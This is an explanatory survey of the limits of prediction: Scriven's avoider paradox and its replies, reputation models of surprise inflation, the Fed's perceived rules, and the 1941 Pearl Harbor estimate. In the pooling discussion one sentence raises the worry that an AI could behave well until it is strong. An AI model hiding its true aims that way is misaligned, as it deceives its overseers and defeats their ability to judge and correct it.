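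Some predictors also have skills that nobody can explain. An experienced doctor may foresee the course of an illness without being able to say how, so an avoider cannot reproduce the doctor's reasoning. The avoider could look for a second doctor with the same skill, or draw lots. Scriven thinks the doctor's advantage lasts only as long as the skill remains unexplained.

Having too many predictors can also defeat an avoider. If he has two options and two predictors each expect a different one, one of them must be right. In general, an avoider with n options can be sure of proving at most n − 1 predictors wrong.

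None of these cases refutes the proof, because each breaks one of its conditions or requires more than it establishes. But they show how hard the third condition is to meet. Scriven applies it to Simon's pollster, who can publish a correct forecast only because she knows two things that the voters do not: how they would have voted without a forecast, and how they will react to one. A single voter who wanted to prove her wrong, and could afford to repeat her research, could make her exact figure incorrect.

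### Who finishes first

Scriven presented his conclusion as a limit on what can be predicted in principle, and philosophers disputed it before it was in print. Patrick Suppes read a reply at a meeting in May 1963 and published it as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson published the most influential reply in 1966.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven's proof depends on a premise he never states. The predictor's failure is interesting only if she is as good as a predictor could possibly be, since otherwise it shows only that she wasn't good enough. She must therefore have perfect knowledge, make no mistakes and be able to do enough calculation. The avoider needs all of this too, or he cannot reproduce her prediction. Both can have perfect knowledge and calculate without error. But how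 much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, because she is predicting what his calculations will lead him to choose, and he is reproducing hers.

The *Compatibility Premise* says that some pair of capacities for calculation would let both the avoider and the predictor finish. Two diagrams show how the premise could be true or false, each with the avoider's capacity on the horizontal axis and the predictor's on the vertical axis. In the first, the area where the avoider finishes and the area where the predictor finishes overlap in the upper right-hand corner, so the premise is true. In the second, the areas never overlap, so the premise is false.

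Suppose the predictor needs 10 units of calculation plus half of whatever the avoider has, and the avoider needs 10 plus half of whatever the predictor has. If each has 20 units, both finish, as in the first diagram. Now suppose each needs one unit more than the other has. Each can finish only by having more than the other, so no pair of amounts lets both finish. The second pattern seems the natural one for an avoider who has to run through the predictor's entire calculation and then act on the result.

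If only the predictor finishes, she succeeds, because the avoider never learns what to avoid. If she does not finish, she can only guess, and the avoider succeeds unless her guess is right.

Lewis and Richardson say that the conclusion the premise leads to is a convincing reason to reject it, and they offer no separate proof that it is false. Their argument will persuade only someone who already believes that a predictor with perfect knowledge and enough calculation must get the right answer. Anyone who believes this has to reject the premise. If she and her opponent both finished their calculations, her prediction would be right because she had made no mistake, and wrong because he had acted against it.

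A predictor cannot solve this problem by reversing her prediction to allow for the avoider's reaction, although many people suggest this when they first hear the argument. However many times she reverses it, she must settle on a final prediction, and an avoider who can finish the calculation will reproduce it.

### Two claims that sound alike

Lewis and Richardson think the hidden premise is easy to miss because ordinary language blurs the difference between saying that for every predictor there is some avoider she cannot predict and saying that there is some avoider no predictor can predict. The same difference separates the true claim that every whole number has a larger one from the false claim that some whole number is larger than all the others.

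Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has an avoider who can defeat her, because someone with greater powers could reproduce her calculation in time. They also accept that for every avoider there is a predictor who can do enough calculation to foresee his choice. Scriven needs the Compatibility Premise because he wants an avoider who is unpredictable in principle.

Scriven could try to do without the Compatibility Premise by imagining an avoider who can calculate for as long as he likes and who delays his choice until he has finished. However much the predictor calculated, this avoider could always calculate more. Lewis and Richardson reply that an avoider may have any limit, however high, but must have some limit. If an unlimited avoider were possible, an unlimited predictor would be too. If the two were matched against each other, neither would stop before finishing. If either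 finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept as possible even in principle.

Scriven's third condition rules out putting off the choice, because it gives the avoider a deadline. With that deadline, the avoider could be unlimited only if he were infinitely fast.

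### Holmes and Moriarty as computer programs

In 2002 the economists Roger Koppl and Barkley Rosser applied the theory of computation to the game between Holmes and Moriarty. They showed that no machine can compute a best reply to every opponent in that game.

Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty each leave the decision to a computer program, and that each program can read the other. Moriarty's program works out which station Holmes's program will choose when it faces Moriarty's program, and sends Moriarty there. Any station Holmes's program chooses will therefore be the wrong one, and it can avoid this only by never giving an answer.

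The result assumes that Moriarty may use any program, that his program has full access to Holmes's, and that there is no deadline. His program can therefore wait for as long as Holmes's takes, so it resembles the unlimited avoider. Holmes could also have his program work out Moriarty's station and choose the other one. Each program would then wait for the other forever, as Lewis and Richardson said of two unlimited opponents. If they have a train to catch, the advantage goes to whichever program can simulate the other and still have time to act. The theorem rules out a Holmes who can beat every opponent, but it does not determine how he would do against a particular Moriarty.

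### A copy of the forecasting computer

Koppl and Rosser's other result is closer to the question of secrecy because it concerns a forecast that nobody reads. They adapted it from David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation. In 1996 Wolpert proved that nobody can build a computer that takes the state of any physical system as input and always predicts its future state correctly before it occurs. This is true even if the system is finite and not chaotic and the computer is infinitely fast.

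The fuller version, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, assumes a universe that can hold two such computers. Each must be able to take questions about the other's answer, and setting up one must not restrict how the other can be set up. The contradiction resembles the liar paradox. The first computer is asked whether the second will answer yes, and the second is asked whether the first will answer no. If the first says yes, it is right only if the second also says yes, which makes the second wrong. If the first says no, it is right only if the second also says no, which again makes the second wrong, so at least one of them must make a mistake in either case.

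Neither computer has to be designed to defeat the other or see the other's answer. Wolpert proves that the limit holds even when the computer is physically isolated from the system it predicts, so hiding its output does not remove the limit. The same proof rules out infallible observation and infallible memory. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he showed that devices that observe, predict or remember share a mathematical structure, and that limits of this kind hold whatever the precise laws of physics. The 1996 result guarantees that one of the two computers will fail to answer some question correctly, but it does not establish how often that will happen.

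Koppl and Rosser brought back the motive to defeat the forecast. Suppose a computer predicts whether the price of wheat will rise or fall, and its owner locks the prediction in a safe. A trader has an exact copy of the computer and gives it the same data. If the copy predicts a rise, he sells enough wheat to make the price fall, and if it predicts a fall, he buys enough to make the price rise. The prediction is then wrong, even though nobody has opened the safe.

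For this to work, the trader needs the same program and data as the forecaster, enough time to act after the copy finishes, and enough money to move the market. Exact copies of a human forecaster do not exist, but the developers of an AI model can run as many copies of it as they like.

The copy does not answer Lewis and Richardson, because in their sense the forecaster never finishes. The trader does have time to act, since the copy runs at the same speed as the original, and a forecast ready at noon leaves four hours if the market closes at four. But to predict the price, the forecaster's computer has to work out what the copy will show, which is the same as what it will show itself. Neither "rise" nor "fall" will be right, because the trader will react to whichever one the copy shows. If the program keeps looking for an answer that stays right after the trader reacts, both it and the copy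 will run for ever, and if a deadline forces it to print something, it will print a guess.

Lewis and Richardson could also point out that a better computer would beat this trader, because it could work out what his copy of the old one would print and therefore what he would do. He could then buy a copy of the better computer, and so on. Although every forecaster has an opponent who can defeat her, no trader can defeat every forecaster. The result therefore supports only the claim that Lewis and Richardson already accept.

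They say that a predictor who cannot finish may still guess right by luck if the avoider does not reproduce her guess. An exact copy of a program with no randomness removes that chance, because it reproduces even the program's guesses, so the forecaster is wrong every time. She could restore an even chance by tossing a coin in private, since the copy cannot reproduce the toss.

### An avoider made of light

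In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026) give a method for building the avoider against any predictor that is a deterministic program and always answers by a fixed deadline. They construct an experiment whose controller has a full description of the experiment, including the controller itself. The controller runs the predictor on that description, reads the predicted outcome and produces the other one.

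Wani and colleagues propose a version with a single photon, a particle of light, in a device that splits its path in two and then rejoins the paths. A setting on one path determines which of two detectors will click. If the predictor names one detector, the controller changes the setting so that the photon reaches the other. The setting must be in place before the photon arrives, so the photon's flight must last long enough to run the predictor and adjust the device, with a safety margin. Avoiding the prediction therefore takes longer than making it, as Lewis and Richardson's objection would suggest. Wani and colleagues calculate that the extra work is modest, and that the experiment stays within practical limits if the predictor is reasonably efficient.

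They also argue that randomness would not help the predictor, because the controller sees the actual answer, including the effect of any coin tosses, before it acts. This is true when the avoider runs the predictor whose answer counts, but not when the forecast is made secretly on another machine, because a private coin toss there would differ from the avoider's half of the time.

Wani and colleagues stress that their result concerns the worst case. The same predictor may be right about nearly every experiment that nobody has designed to defeat it. They also describe a defence, which is to keep the result of any analysis of the current experiment from reaching a control that can affect its outcome. Engineers may still log the result or use it in the next run. With that connection cut, their proof no longer applies and a predictor could in principle be right every time. The avoider must be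 unable to use the predictor, or a working copy of it, in time to affect the outcome, so keeping the prediction secret is not enough.

### Predictors inside the world

Some philosophers think Lewis and Richardson's reply misplaces the problem. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish a predictor inside the universe from an imaginary observer outside it. They suppose that everything in the universe follows from its earlier state. A predictor inside must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and the avoider later learns what she wrote and does the opposite. If *P* is her prediction and *A* his action, she needs *P* = *A*, but he makes sure that *A* = not-*P*, so no prediction satisfies both conditions.

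The outside observer can foresee that the predictor will write 0 and that the avoider will therefore choose 1, because his own prediction does not affect what happens. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that Scriven was wrong to say that the information implies no definite choice. The facts determine what the avoider will do, but if the predictor wrote down that choice, the avoider would make a different one.

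They also reject the idea that the problem comes down to speed of calculation. If both sides are limited, an avoider who is faster than the given predictor can defeat her. If both are infinitely fast, the answer flips endlessly between 0 and 1. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, she can win, but only by waiting until the avoider has no time left to react, which hardly counts as predicting. They therefore require her to commit a definite time before he acts.

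That requirement works when he can read her prediction, since he then needs only a moment to do the opposite. It doesn't help much when he has to recompute the prediction, because an enormously powerful predictor could reach her answer by a calculation that he couldn't finish in the time available, or even in a lifetime. Rummens and Cuypers think it makes no real difference whether the avoider reads the prediction or works it out. That may be true for the logic of the paradox, but the difference matters greatly for secrecy, where Lewis and Richardson's objection still applies.

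Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, makes the same distinction between hidden and revealed predictions. She notes that Scriven's version, in which the prediction is simulated, raises questions about who can calculate faster. Forcing the predictor to reveal her answer removes those questions, because no amount of time or computing power lets the predictor get ahead of a device that receives her answer before it acts. In Ismael's account, the difference is whether the prediction interferes with the event. She adds that such interference is negligible for tides but very disruptive in social life, because people's behaviour depends on what they think others expect of them.

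Ismael also doubts that anyone inside the universe could have the perfect knowledge that Lewis and Richardson grant to both sides. Nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here a minute from now can depend on events whose effects have not yet reached us. A predictor can collect facts forever without being sure that nothing relevant is missing. The same goes for the avoider, who has to know what the predictor knows and when the predictor's information stops.

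Rummens and Cuypers also argue that the avoider can recompute a prediction he hasn't seen only if he has learned about the conditions that produced it, through earlier contact with the predictor or through intermediaries. A predictor who wants to stop him therefore has to hide her data and methods as well as the forecast.

Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that the paradox doesn't require the predictor to reveal the prediction or be inside the universe. As Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. On this view, the avoider only needs to be able to carry out the predictor's procedure. Any predictor who uses that procedure will then fail, even one outside the universe. Rummens replied in 2024 that this is artificial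 mathematics with no bearing on physical agents. Gijsbers's condition seems right for an avoider who never sees the prediction, but real opponents may well not meet it.

Takács sides with Gijsbers and argues that secrecy cannot remove the limit, because a predictor cannot keep a prediction secret from herself. In the central example, Peter has complete data about his own brain, and his computer shows him what he is going to decide. Reading the screen changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer hold, but it may also remain true. A man who reads that he will have breakfast tomorrow will probably still have it, which makes the prediction a fixed point, one that stays true after he reads it. Takács also accepts that a secret prediction about a completely independent person can be correct, as when someone writes down how Jacob will vote and posts him the letter, which he opens after the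 election. The argument is therefore strongest for people who try to predict themselves and want to be wrong, and it does little to show that Jacob could have made the forecast in the letter false.

### When the avoider is slower or knows less

A slower avoider is in the part of Lewis and Richardson's diagram where only the predictor finishes. He may know exactly how she reasons and still be unable to repeat her reasoning in time. He can catch up if she has to commit to her prediction early. For example, when a calculation takes her a day and him a month, he can finish it if she commits two months before he decides. Extra time doesn't help an avoider who lacks her data unless he uses it to find out more.

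An opponent who can't recompute the prediction may still be able to avoid it with a coarser guess, because he only needs to know one option that the forecaster does not expect. If there are ten options and he is sure that she expects one of the first three, he can take any of the other seven.

Scriven's formula can be extended to an avoider who is less sure than that. Suppose he names the option that he thinks she expects, is right with probability *q*, and chooses at random among the rest. If he has named the wrong option, he still has only one chance in *n* − 1 of picking the one she expects. Compared with drawing lots among all *n* options, his gain is

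*u*(*nq* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

If the opponent always guesses the prediction correctly, his gain equals Scriven's *u*/*n*. If he guesses at chance level, with *q* = 1/*n*, his gain is zero. With two options and a guess that is right 60% of the time, he gains a tenth of the value of surprise, compared with half if he could recompute the prediction exactly.

The gain can also be negative, and this is the main danger for a weaker avoider. A predictor who knows more than he does may also foresee his guess. If she can tell that he will expect her to say "left" and will therefore go right, she will predict "right" and catch him every time. He would have done better to toss a coin, which requires no knowledge of her. It gives him an even chance however clever she is, as long as she can neither foresee nor influence how it lands. But when one road is better than the other, the coin sends him down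 the worse one half of the time.

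## A government that plans surprise inflation

A government that has borrowed in its own currency gains when prices rise faster than its lenders expected, because it repays them in money that buys less. Surprise inflation can also lower unemployment for a time, since firms sell at higher prices while still paying the wages they agreed earlier. Both gains disappear if people see the inflation coming, because lenders then charge more interest and workers ask for higher pay. A government with such a plan would therefore keep it secret. From the late 1970s, economists argued that secrecy would not help, because people who know what the government wants can predict the inflation.

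These people only want to avoid losing money. Unlike Scriven's avoider, they don't need to recompute an exact prediction, and they aren't trying to prove anybody wrong.

### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, studied governments that always make the best decision for the current situation. Engineers can control a machine this way because its behaviour depends only on past and present settings, but people also respond to what they expect the government to do later.

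One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, although these are expensive. People can foresee this, so unless the law forbids it they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government may have no plan for levees when the first house goes up, but the builders predict one because they know what the government will want once people live there. A statement that it would never build levees would probably not deter them.

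Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual level only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that does what looks best each year ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than if it had kept prices stable.

The usual planning method fails if people have even some idea of how policy decisions change with conditions, such as that governments tend to cut taxes in recessions. Kydland and Prescott did not assume that people forecast policy perfectly, but to conclude that the government gains nothing at all from inflating, they needed Muth's stronger assumption that people's forecasts are right on average.

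### Working out the government's choice

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave a version that is simple enough to work by hand. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that the public expects. The government's loss in each period is

(*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit from surprise inflation. The government tries to minimize the loss, and a negative loss is a net gain. Barro and Gordon illustrate the possible size of the benefit using the US public debt, which was about $1 trillion in 1981. Each percentage point of surprise inflation would have reduced the debt's real value by about $10 billion, roughly what the government earned from creating money in the whole year.

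By the time the government acts, people have signed their contracts and πᵉ is fixed. Raising inflation slightly then adds harm at a rate of *a*π and benefit at a rate of *b*. The government raises inflation until the two rates are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, it chooses inflation of 2.

The public can solve the same problem, so it expects inflation of 2. Nobody is surprised, and the government has a loss of 2. If it could bind itself to zero inflation and everyone knew this, the loss would be 0. The full set of losses is as follows.

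| | Public expects 0 | Public expects 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Government chooses 2 | −2 | 2 |

The government does better by 2 if it inflates, whatever the public expects, so the public can predict its choice in one step of reasoning. Holmes and Moriarty, by contrast, reasoned in a circle because Holmes's best station depended on which one Moriarty guessed. With a different loss function, the government's best choice could also depend on πᵉ, and the public would then have to look for a fixed point, as Simon's pollster did.

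In Barro and Gordon's model, the government has the same aims as a typical citizen, so it has no enemy. Citizens would be better off if surprise inflation fooled them all. But each of them does better by forecasting inflation correctly, and no single person's forecast affects the overall outcome, so the plan fails.

Private information still helps a little. Suppose that *b* is 1 in ordinary times and 3 in an emergency, that both are equally likely, and that only the government knows the value of *b* when it acts. The government sets inflation at 1 or 3 accordingly, while the public, which has to sign its contracts beforehand, expects 2. Inflation always differs from what the public expected, but it is too low as often as it is too high. The loss is 1.5 in either case, compared with 2 when *b* is always 2. The public understands how the government behaves, and its forecasts are wrong only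 because it doesn't know the current value of *b*.

### Keeping a promise for the sake of reputation

A binding promise would solve the government's problem, but governments can usually change their own laws. Barro and Gordon therefore asked whether the fear of losing trust could solve it instead. Suppose people believe the government's announced inflation rate if inflation in the previous period matched their expectations. If it didn't, they expect inflation of 2 for one period and then trust the government again.

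A government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period. If it cares even slightly less about the next period than this one, it will break the promise, and people know this. They would believe a promise of slightly higher inflation, because the government would gain less by breaking it. If the government gives next-period losses 90% of the weight of current ones, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is about 0.11. This is much closer to 0 than to 2, so reputation achieves most of what a binding promise would.

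The argument fails if everyone knows when the government will leave office. It will inflate in its last period, so it has no trust to protect in the period before and will inflate then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Even without a known end, the model has many possible outcomes, depending on how long people withhold their trust. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, made a similar criticism of reputation models in general. They tend to have many equilibria, or conclusions that are very sensitive to small changes in who knows what, and it isn't clear why millions of separate people would settle on the best outcome.

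### When the public is unsure of the type

In the models so far, the public knows the government's type for certain. *Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) and *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro, 1986) drop that assumption. In Barro's version there are two types of government with the same tastes. The strict type can bind itself and always chooses zero inflation, while the flexible type can't bind itself and does whatever serves it best. The public initially assigns probability *q* to the government being strict, and can learn its type only from what it does.

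With a single period, the flexible government chooses 2 as before. The public expects 2(1 − *q*), the average of 0 and 2 weighted by how likely each type is. The surprise is therefore 2*q*, and the loss is 2 − 4*q*. If the public is sure the government is flexible, *q* = 0 and the loss is 2, as before. With *q* = 0.6, the public expects 0.8, the surprise is 1.2 and the loss is −0.4, so the government gains.

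With two periods, the flexible government has to consider what its first choice will reveal. If it inflates in the first period, the public learns its type and expects inflation of 2 in the second. If it chooses zero, it looks like the strict type and can inflate later. Suppose it counts both periods equally and the public expects zero inflation in the first. Its losses are then as follows.

| Flexible government's plan | First period | Second period | Total |
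|---|---|---|---|
| Inflate at once | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Imitate, then inflate (*q* = 0.6) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Imitate, then inflate (*q* = 0.3) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With *q* = 0.6, the flexible government does better by imitating the strict one. Both types choose zero inflation in the first period. Economists call it *pooling* when agents of different types behave alike. The public correctly predicts zero inflation and learns nothing about which type is in charge. It knows that a flexible government would inflate in the second period, but it cannot fully protect itself because the government might be strict. Some people worry that an AI could pool in the same way, behaving well until it is strong.

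With *q* = 0.3, the public is too suspicious for the flexible government to gain by always imitating a strict one. It can't simply inflate at once either, because if the public expected that, it would take zero inflation in the first period as proof of strictness, and the government could then fool it completely in the second. In the solution to Barro's equations, the flexible government imitates with probability 3/7 and inflates otherwise. Zero inflation in the first period then raises the public's estimate of the probability that the government is strict from 0.3 to 0.5, which is just enough to make the flexible government indifferent between inflating now and waiting.

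A longer term of office makes imitation more attractive. In the undiscounted version of Barro's model, the flexible government will certainly imitate as long as *q* is at least 1/2 with one period left, 1/4 with two, 1/8 with three, and so on. If the public gives it only a 5% chance of being strict and it has 20 periods in office, it will choose zero inflation for the first 15. A small doubt about its type can therefore stop the unravelling that a known last period would otherwise cause, and surprise inflation may come after many periods of zero inflation.

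Barro found it puzzling that a record of zero inflation does not always reassure people. Once the flexible government starts to randomise, each further period of zero inflation makes the public more confident that the government is strict. But a flexible government also becomes more likely to inflate as the final period approaches. In his basic model the two effects cancel out, and expected inflation stays the same. A strict government may then deliver less inflation than people expect for many periods in a row. The public's forecasts are still right on average when the governments that did inflate are included, though an observer of the strict government alone might think the public irrational.

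The public's doubt hurts a strict government. In the second period of the example with *q* = 0.6, the public expects inflation of 0.8. A strict government chooses zero anyway and suffers a loss of 1.6, while a flexible one would have gained 0.4. In practice this loss might be a recession. In an earlier version of their paper, Backus and Driffill (1984) showed why trying to bring inflation down can cause a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible.

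The room for surprise thus grows with the probability that the public gives to the wrong type of government. A flexible government can most surprise a public that is almost sure its government is strict, even though that public has very little doubt. In the one-period model, the public reasons correctly and knows exactly what each type would do. It doesn't know only which type it faces, and the surprise is directly proportional to *q*.

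Pooling also depends on the strict government having no way to set itself apart. Driffill, in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, allowed for broader doubt about the government's preferences and still found pooling. He compared this with a model by John Vickers in which the strict government reveals itself by holding inflation lower than the other type is willing to. An honest government can therefore sometimes prove its type, but only with a policy that an impostor would lose too much by copying.

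Some historical evidence supports the idea that the public learns a policymaker's type from experience. King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, fitted a model with committed and uncommitted policymakers to American inflation between 1969 and 2005, and used professional forecasts to infer what people believed about them. They found evidence that policymakers were uncommitted before 1980 and committed afterwards. The model's fit to the history doesn't rule out other explanations, such as changes in economists' understanding of inflation.

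### Players who never learn to predict each other

The public in Barro's model considers only two types of government and knows how each would behave. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that learning can fail when the possible types form a continuous range and the two sides have opposed interests.

Their example is a game in which two people each show a coin every day, heads or tails. *A* wins if the coins match, and *B* wins if they don't. If both show heads, *B* buys *A* an ice-cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. When *B* wins, *A* buys her a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Each player knows how much they like each prize, but not how much the other player does.

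As with Holmes and Moriarty, no pair of firm choices suits both players, so they can both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random and the other roughly knows the odds. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both choices are worth exactly the same to her. If heads is even slightly better, she shows heads every time. For *B* to randomise, her liking for chips, coke and the rest would have to balance exactly, given her forecast of *A*. If her tastes could have taken any value within a range, the chance of an exact balance is zero, so on any given day at least one of them is predicting badly.

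James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, which is harder to prove because patient players might find elaborate patterns to follow. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The underlying game has two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In every equilibrium, both players use all their options with some probability.
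- A small random amount changes each payoff. Nature draws these amounts once, before play begins, and each player sees only their own. Both players know the odds of each possible draw.
- Both players are perfectly rational, and both care less about the future than about the present, by however little.
- They learn about each other only by watching what the other does.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young mean by this that the average squared error of that player's forecasts never settles to zero. This holds however the players learn and whatever they believe at the start. In the published version, the forecast odds differ substantially from the true ones in a positive fraction of rounds. That fraction may be small, and the players may predict each other well in the other rounds.

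Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They showed that players in an endlessly repeated game who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict each other accurately, if each starts with beliefs compatible with the strategies the others actually use. Giving the opponent's true strategy any positive probability, however small, is enough to meet this condition.

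The two results are consistent because Kalai and Lehrer's condition fails in the coin game. Suppose each player thinks the other shows heads with some fixed probability and tries to learn that probability. Each will then nearly always strictly prefer one side of the coin and show it with certainty. As their estimates change, they will switch sides, so neither behaves in any of the ways the other thought possible. The economist John Nachbar argued that it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that avoids this problem in such games.

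In Barro's model, by contrast, the public's list of possible government types includes the true one. But Kalai and Lehrer's result guarantees only that players eventually predict their opponents' actions accurately. The public can correctly predict 15 periods of zero inflation without learning whether its government is strict, and the government may leave office before the guarantee takes effect.

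Foster and Young's result applies better to Holmes and Moriarty than to a government planning inflation. It requires an opponent whose best move depends on what the other side expects, and Barro and Gordon's government would choose 2 whatever people expected. It also assumes perfect rationality, so it doesn't cover people who toss a coin whenever two choices are nearly equal. Finally, it concerns the players' own predictions. An outside observer may find that heads and tails come up in steady proportions over the long run, even while the players keep misjudging each other's next move.

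### What forecasters know about the Federal Reserve

In Barro and Gordon's model, the public knows *a* and *b* exactly. Economists can test how realistic this assumption is by examining how well outsiders know the rule a central bank uses to set interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, is a favourable case for the assumption because it explains its strategy in public and professional forecasters have strong financial reasons to understand it.

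Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam (2024), in *Perceptions about Monetary Policy*, estimated what forecasters believed the rule was. They used 461 monthly surveys from January 1985 to May 2023, each covering 30 to 50 institutions, with a total of about 120,000 individual forecasts. The forecasters predicted the Fed's interest rate, inflation and growth up to five quarters ahead. Bauer and colleagues used the growth forecasts to calculate the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its sustainable level.

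The method compares forecasts within one survey. If one forecaster expects an output gap of 2% and an interest rate of 1%, and another expects a gap of 4% and a rate of 2%, both seem to believe that the Fed raises its rate by half a point for each extra point of output, a perceived response of 0.5. The perceived response averaged about 0.5 over the whole period but ranged from 0 to about 1.5. With output 2% above its sustainable level, forecasters would have expected no change in the rate when the perceived response was lowest and an increase of three points when it was highest.

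The Fed's actual rule may have changed too, so this range does not measure error. A better measure is how far market interest rates jump when the Fed announces a decision. Bauer and colleagues estimate that these surprises would be 50% less volatile if everyone fully knew the rule. Much of the surprise therefore seems to come from uncertainty about the Fed's type, even though the Fed tries to be understood. The researchers report that their finding is compatible with a 2023 argument by Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson that the surprises are partly predictable because investors do not know the rule. In an earlier version of their paper, Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam (2022) found that the perceived rule also helps explain forecasters' errors about the Fed's future rate.

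People who judge a central bank only by its past behaviour can take years longer to learn what it will do next than people who listen to its announcements. In 2011 the Fed announced that it would hold its rate near zero until at least the middle of 2013. The response to output that people expected from the Fed fell to about zero immediately. An estimate based on the Fed's decisions over the previous seven years didn't reach zero until 2015, when the Fed was already preparing to raise rates again.

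Outsiders found the Fed harder to predict during the inflation that followed the Covid-19 pandemic. The Fed's commitment to stable prices was public, and it eventually raised its rate faster than at any time in 40 years. Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam (2024) found in *Changing Perceptions and Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy* that forecasters did not anticipate this response. In September 2021, those who expected more inflation did not expect higher interest rates. The perceived rate response to each additional percentage point of inflation stayed near zero until after the first rate increase in March 2022, and reached about one percentage point only in 2023.

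Bond prices show the same delay. Between January 2014 and March 2022, unexpectedly high inflation figures had almost no effect on the interest rate on two-year government bonds. From April 2022 to May 2024, a figure 0.1 percentage points higher than expected raised that rate by 0.096 points.

Bauer and colleagues conclude that people did not know how strongly the Fed would respond to inflation and found out by watching it act. A belief that the inflation would soon pass does not explain why forecasters expected so little response. In December 2021 a quarter of them expected inflation to average at least 3% over the following year, and even those who expected high inflation thought the Fed would do little about it. If they had instead believed that the Fed was deliberately waiting, under its policy of making up for earlier periods of low inflation, long-term interest rates should have responded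 to the inflation figures in 2021, and they hardly did. Forecasters were also just as slow to change their view of the European Central Bank, which had no such policy. Fed officials may not have known in 2021 how they would respond either, so it would be unfair to blame outsiders for failing to infer it.

The forecasters knew the Fed's general aim and had no doubt that it could raise rates, yet they badly misjudged how far it would raise them. Similar mistakes would help a government planning surprise inflation only if they led the public to expect too little inflation. Suppose that *b* is really 2 in Barro and Gordon's model. If the public thinks it is 1.5, it expects inflation of 1.5, and the government's loss falls from 2 to 1. If the public thinks it is 2.5, it expects inflation of 2.5, and the loss rises to 3. A government that is merely hard to predict gains nothing on average, so to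 benefit from secrecy it has to make people think it is stricter than it is.

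## Guessing an enemy's secret plans in 1941, 1962 and 1973

A government that plans a surprise attack hides its plans and may lay false clues, unlike the Federal Reserve, which wants outsiders to understand it. Its enemies still know roughly what forces it has and what it wants, and their intelligence services try to work out the rest. In 1941, eight months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, two American officers in Hawaii described one much like it. In 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the director of the CIA suspected that it would. In 1973 Israeli intelligence was confident that Egypt would not attack, and changed its mind only on the morning of the war.

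### A dawn raid on Oahu

On 31 March 1941, Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, commander of the Naval Base Defense Air Force, and Major General Frederick Martin, commander of the Hawaiian Air Force, signed a *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). It concerned how a war with Japan might begin on Oahu, the island where the Pacific Fleet was based, at Pearl Harbor.

Bellinger and Martin based their forecast on Japan's past conduct, interests and ships. Japan had never declared war before opening hostilities. A successful raid might keep American forces from taking the offensive in the western Pacific for a long time. Japan had eight aircraft carriers, four of which could reach at least 30 knots, and a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence. They concluded that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come from the air,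 probably from carriers within 300 miles.

Bellinger and Martin also considered the time of day. A dawn attack would very probably surprise the defenders despite any patrols, but the Americans would then have all day to hunt for the carriers. After a dusk attack the carriers could escape in the dark, but somebody might see them approaching during the day. A midday attack had both disadvantages and no compensating advantage. They added that an attack by a single submarine might mean that a carrier was nearby.

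On 7 December six Japanese carriers launched their planes a little over 200 miles north of Oahu, and the first bombs fell shortly before 8 a.m. Japan had not declared war. More than an hour before the attack, an American destroyer had sunk a small Japanese submarine near the harbour entrance, but the destroyer's report did not lead to an alert.

The guess was good because Japan had few ways to cripple the fleet, and one was clearly better than the others. A dawn raid was attractive even against defenders who had thought of it, just as inflation suited Barro and Gordon's government whatever the public expected. But nobody could have inferred the date, 7 December, from Japan's aims. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964), who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, distinguished between facts that an enemy hides and things that nobody can know yet because they are undecided. No spy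 could have learned the date in March 1941, because Japan's leaders did not finally decide on war until 1 December.

Bellinger and Martin had foreseen this kind of attack but not this particular one, and they could not keep up a full defence every day. They wanted daily patrols in all directions, as far out to sea as possible, but had enough planes and crews to sustain them only for a very short time. They therefore ruled out such patrols unless other intelligence showed that a raid was likely within a narrow period. Readiness on the ground was also hard to sustain. Keeping every plane ready, with fighters able to take off within four minutes, would have needed all personnel. The levels that left normal training largely undisturbed had at most a quarter of the planes ready, at two to four hours' notice, and the attack of 7 December was over in about two hours.

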